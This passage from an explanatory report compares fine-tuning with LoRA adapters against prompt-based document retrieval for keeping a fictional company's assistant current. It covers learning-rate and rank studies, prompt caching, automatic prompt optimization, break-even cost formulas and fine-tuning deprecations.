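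The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

Harwick could use a similar plan, even though it doesn't make medical devices. For example, staff could add only approved policies, run the same 1,000 questions before each update goes live, and restore the previous version if more than two answers get worse. The draft would have failed the approval condition on either route.

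## What each route costs to tune and to run

Someone has to decide how to make an update before Harwick can run its 1,000 test questions on it. Training has at least seven settings, and a bad choice can ruin the model. The prompt's settings can't damage the model, but Harwick pays for the model to reread the prompt with every question.

### The settings for training

Batch size is the number of texts whose gradients the software averages for each step. An adapter's rank is the number of columns in its matrix B, which limits how much the adapter can hold. The table shows what tends to go wrong with each setting.

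| Setting | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | The model hardly learns | Steps overshoot, and the model may stop making sense |
| Number of passes | The model learns the fact poorly | The model memorises the wording and forgets other things |
| Batch size | Steps are noisy | An adapter learns less from the same data |
| Adapter rank | The adapter runs out of room | Training takes more memory for little gain |
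| Layers with an adapter | The model learns more slowly | Training costs slightly more |
| Rewritten versions of each fact | The model repeats the fact but can't apply it | Harwick pays to write and check more text |
| Share of old data | The model forgets | Each pass teaches less about the new facts |

The learning rate, which Bayes' rule doesn't have, is usually the setting that matters most in gradient training. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on worked mathematics problems. The next table shows the percentage of test problems the trained model solved at six of their twelve learning rates, averaged over three runs.

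| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000011 | 9.8 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.000063 | 15.5 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| 0.0002 | 20.0 | 17.5 | 15.9 |
| 0.00063 | 18.0 | 20.5 | 19.6 |
| 0.0011 | 11.7 | 19.8 | 20.3 |
| 0.0036 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

With a batch size of 64, a learning rate ten times too low gave a score about a third below the model's best, and a learning rate six times too high left it with almost no correct answers. The best learning rate rose with the batch size, but the best score hardly changed.

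The curvature of the loss explains the sudden collapse. In a bowl-shaped loss with a curvature of 10.5, the figure for the coin after forty tosses, the slope is 1.05 when a weight is 0.1 away from its best value. A learning rate of 0.095 moves the weight to its best value in one step. A rate of 0.25 moves it by 0.26, so it lands 0.16 away on the other side, and each later step takes it farther away. The weight diverges like this at any rate above 2 divided by the curvature. A network has many directions with different curvatures, and the direction with the highest curvature sets the limit.

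Lee and colleagues compared plain LoRA with nine variants. One of them, PiSSA, starts the adapter from the largest components of the existing weights. On a small Qwen3 model, this made the steepest curvature about ten times as high as with plain LoRA, and PiSSA's best learning rate was about a tenth of plain LoRA's.

A badly chosen learning rate can therefore make one method look better than another. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that at a rate of 0.000001, plain LoRA scored 52.8% on school mathematics problems and a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.1%. At 0.0001, plain LoRA scored 75.5% and the best variant was less than a tenth of a point ahead. Lee and colleagues reviewed 64 studies of LoRA variants and found that 46 presented results at only one learning rate. When they tuned the rate for each method, the methods' best scores differed by only one or two points.

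Comparisons of prompting with fine-tuning have the same weakness. In their tests of agents, Mirtaheri and colleagues trained every adapter at a learning rate of 0.00001, a twentieth of the lowest rate that worked best for plain LoRA in the mathematics results. A higher rate might have narrowed the large gap they found between learning through the weights and learning through the context, although they used reinforcement learning and self-distillation, which may need different rates.

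### Rank, placement and rules of thumb

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares training adapters of rank 1 to 512 with training all the weights of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, searching for the best learning rate in each case. On datasets of ordinary size, high-rank adapters learned as well as full training did. Low-rank adapters learned as fast at first, then slowed as they ran out of capacity.

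A rough calculation suggests that rank is unlikely to be the obstacle for the Harwick press release. Thinking Machines cites earlier research finding that a network can store about two bits per weight after long training. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million weights, so it could hold about 6 million bits. Text usually contains about one bit per token that the model can't already predict. Even five million tokens of documents, the most that Slocum and colleagues usually needed for one false fact, would therefore take only about 5 million bits to store word for word. The documents also repeat each other, so the fact itself needs far less space.

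An adapter's placement mattered more than its rank. Many developers used to put adapters only on the attention layers. Thinking Machines compared two adapters of about 250 million weights each, one on the attention layers and one on the small networks that follow them. The second learned more, and adding adapters to the attention layers as well brought no further improvement. In a test on 10,000 reasoning examples, adapters fell further behind full training as the batch size grew, and a higher rank did not help.

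Thinking Machines also found that an adapter's best learning rate is about ten times the best rate for full training. Preliminary evidence suggested a factor of about 15 for runs under about 100 steps. But Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, part of the documentation for its training service, recommends 20 to 100 times the rate for full training, depending on model size. The difference between 10 and 100 matters, because in the results for Gemma with a batch size of 64, a rate ten times the best one lowered the score to zero.

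Researchers also disagree about whether changing an adapter's rank requires a new learning rate. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, however, reports that the best rate shifts whenever the rank changes, and gives a formula to predict the shift. Both could be right, because the software that Thinking Machines used divides the adapter's output by its rank, which cancels most of the effect. A developer who leaves out this division may have to search for a new learning rate after changing the rank.

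These studies measured skills such as mathematics and following instructions, so the values that worked best in them may not suit teaching a model new facts. The earlier findings on varied documents, old data and repeated passes came from different models and material, so Harwick can't combine them into a recipe.

### The cost of the search

The full version of the Gemma experiment covered five methods, three batch sizes and twelve learning rates, with three runs of each combination, for a total of 540 training runs on one model and one kind of task. Across the whole study, Lee and colleagues considered seven ranks, six batch sizes and up to sixteen learning rates. Trying every combination for a single method would take 672 runs. If Harwick also tried three values each for the number of passes, the number of rewritten versions and the share of old data, it would need 18,144 runs.

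Instead of searching the whole grid, Lee and colleagues recommend fixing the batch size at a small or medium value and searching for the learning rate first. With PiSSA, they reached only 16.1% when they fixed the rate at 0.00002 and tried different batch sizes. When they fixed the batch size and tried different rates, they reached about 20.6% with each of three batch sizes. Ten rates, each 1.8 times the last, would cover the range from 0.00001 to 0.0018, which includes the best rate in every column of the Gemma table.

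Adapters also reduce the computation and memory each training run needs. For each table of weights with N rows and N columns, full training takes about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to calculate the output, N² to pass the gradient back to earlier layers, and N² to calculate the gradient for the table itself. An adapter of rank R replaces the third N² with 6NR. With N = 4,096 and R = 8, the total is about 67% of full training's. Memory use falls by a larger proportion, because the software doesn't store gradients and other working numbers for the original weights.

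Each trial also needs tests of both the new facts and the old abilities, and the two may favour different settings. Suppose one learning rate gives 95% correct answers about Harwick's policies and 88% on unrelated questions, while a lower rate gives 85% and 94%. The better choice depends on how much damage each kind of mistake would do, which the training loss doesn't measure. The best model from ten trials also probably owes some of its score to luck on the questions used to choose it, so Harwick should test it again on new ones.

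### The settings for the prompt

On the prompt route, Harwick has to choose how many passages to retrieve and how long they should be. If the search returns too few, the right policy may be missing. If the passages are too short, a passage might contain "Customers have 30 days" but not the heading that limits the rule to online orders.

Long passages cost more. They can also make the answers worse, as Lampinen and colleagues found with Gemini 1.5 Flash, although seven irrelevant documents did little harm in Derehag's tests. So Harwick has to test prompt length with its own documents and model.

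Order also affects accuracy, as it did with LLaMA-7B's news items. Newer and larger models may be less sensitive, but a new layout still needs testing.

The order of text in the prompt also affects the price. With prompt caching, a provider can save the key-value cache for a text and reuse it for later questions. Each token's stored numbers depend on the tokens before it, so a change near the beginning makes the cache unusable for everything after it. Harwick should therefore put its stable documents first and the customer's question last. Caching saves little if a search picks different passages for each question.

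A system that keeps adding to its prompt also needs a rule for when the space runs out. Mirtaheri and colleagues compared two rules for their agents' records. One deleted the oldest record to make room for a new one, and the other stopped adding records at the first one that didn't fit. They tried each rule both with the best attempt from every round, even if it had failed, and with at most one successful attempt per task. The best combination kept successful attempts and stopped adding records when the space was full.

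That rule also works well with caching, because the beginning of the prompt never changes. But it would be a bad choice for Harwick, since a full prompt would keep the old returns policy and leave out the new one. For facts that go out of date, the rule has to remove a document when another replaces it.

### Automatic prompt optimization

GEPA and ACE, two of the methods compared in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, automate part of this work. In each round of GEPA, the model answers some questions with the current instructions. A language model then examines the failures and proposes new instructions, such as "Check the date of each policy before answering." The software scores these on a small set of validation questions, and the next round starts from the best versions.

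ACE edits its playbook one entry at a time, with instructions to add, keep or drop each one, because rewriting the whole playbook each time tends to make it shorter and vaguer.

Both methods need many answers from the model. If GEPA tries 50 versions of the instructions on 50 questions each, that takes 2,500 answers, and running the language model that proposes the changes costs extra. Harwick may also have to repeat the process when its tasks change, since ACE and GEPA both did worse when the questions moved from finance to biology, though ACE was slightly more stable. Keeping a separate prompt for each kind of question could avoid this, if the software can identify which kind it has received.

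### When training pays for itself

Suppose Harwick's policies and manuals come to 100,000 tokens, and customers ask 1,000 questions a day. Each question and its instructions take 500 tokens, and each answer takes 300. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Including all the documents in the prompt costs $0.20 per question, and the question, instructions and answer add $0.004.

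With caching, reading the documents costs $0.10 per million tokens, or $0.01 per question. Saving a cache for 12 hours costs $5 per million tokens, so caching the documents twice a day costs $1, or $0.001 per question. The total is $0.015 per question with caching and $0.204 without. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same reading prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5, $2 per million tokens without caching and $0.10 with it, but Anthropic's caches last at most an hour.

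For the weights route, Harwick would have to use an older model, because OpenAI lists fine-tuning prices only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Training GPT-4.1 costs $25 per million tokens. Running the trained model costs $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, or $0.0051 per question without the documents in the prompt.

Harwick first has Sol write ten versions of its documents, for about $12, and mixes them with as much ordinary text. Three passes through these two million tokens cost $150, if OpenAI charges for every pass. Harwick tests each trained model on 500 questions about its policies and 1,000 unrelated ones, which costs $7.65. The number of questions after which training becomes cheaper is

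break-even = (g + k(mt + e)) / (a − b)

Here g is the cost of writing the training text and k is the number of training runs. Each run uses m million tokens at a price of t per million and costs e to test. A question costs a with the documents in the prompt and b with the trained model. For ten runs of GPT-4.1 and a cached prompt, this gives

(12 + 10 × (6 × 25 + 7.65)) / (0.015 − 0.0051) ≈ 160,000

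| Trained model | Runs | Cost of training | Break-even without caching | Break-even with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | $170 | 850 | 17,000 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | $1,589 | 8,000 | 160,000 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | $44 | 220 | 3,200 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | $332 | 1,600 | 24,000 |

At 1,000 questions a day, ten fine-tuning runs of GPT-4.1 would recover their cost in eight days without caching, but in more than five months with it. Ignoring caching can therefore underestimate the payback time by a factor of twenty. Optimizing the prompt is cheaper than searching for training settings. The 2,500 answers in the GEPA example would cost about $35 with caching, as long as the changing instructions come after the documents.

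Changes to the facts raise the cost of training further. On the prompt route, Harwick replaces the document and pays $0.50 to save the new cache. On the weights route, it pays about $170 for another run of GPT-4.1, even if the old settings still work. Fine-tuning is then cheaper overall if

n(a − b) > F + uR

where n is the number of questions, F is the cost of the first round of training, u is the number of later updates and R is the cost of each. Over a year with monthly changes, Harwick would save about $3,600 on questions and spend about $3,600 on training. With weekly changes, it would lose money. GPT-4.1 mini would still come out ahead, because retraining it costs only $44, but a small model from 2025 may give worse answers than Sol.

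The result also depends heavily on how much training text the model needs. If Harwick's documents contained 200 facts and each needed a million tokens, the low end of Slocum and colleagues' range, the text would cost $2,000 to write and $5,000 to train on once. With caching, a single run would then pay for itself after about 700,000 questions. Harwick's policies probably need less text, since they don't contradict anything the model has already learned.

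Retrieval also weakens the case for training. If a search finds the right 1,000 tokens, Sol can read them for $0.002 without caching. OpenAI charges $0.0025 for each use of its search tool, bringing the total to $0.0085 per question. Ten training runs of GPT-4.1 would recover their cost after about 470,000 questions.

Some per-token prices depend on the length of the prompt. Anthropic charges $0.10 per million input tokens for Claude Haiku 5.5, but $0.50 if the prompt has more than 100,000 tokens. Harwick's documents and a 500-token question would exceed that threshold and cost $0.05 without caching. Cutting 500 tokens from the documents would lower this to $0.01.

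These figures leave out staff time. If an employee took a minute to check each of the 1,500 test answers, checking one training run would take 25 hours and checking ten would take 250. Automatic grading would reduce this, but Harwick would first have to confirm that it graded correctly.

### Whether customers can still fine-tune

Harwick might not be able to fine-tune GPT-4.1 at any price. Since 7 May 2026, OpenAI has not accepted fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model with it. Since 2 July, it has also refused customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs only until 6 January 2027.

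Fine-tuned models are also shut down along with their base models. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, including all their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. It had already scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for removal on 23 October 2026 (*Deprecations*). A company that finished fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 21 November 2026 could use it for 54 days. At Harwick's rate, it would answer 54,000 questions in that time, a third of the number needed to recover the cost of ten runs if the alternative is a cached prompt.

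Such a shutdown disrupts the prompt route less, because Harwick can give the same documents to the replacement model. Harwick should still repeat its tests and may have to revise its instructions.

A company that wants to keep its training can use an open-weight model, such as Qwen3 or Gemma, and store a copy of the files. According to Thinking Machines, training an adapter needs only slightly more hardware than running the model, and one server can run many adapters at once. Harwick would then pay for machines instead of tokens, even during hours when nobody asks a question. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, a suitable machine would cost $48 a day, whereas answering 1,000 questions with a cached prompt costs $15. Even if training were free, the machine would be cheaper only above about 3,200 questions a day.
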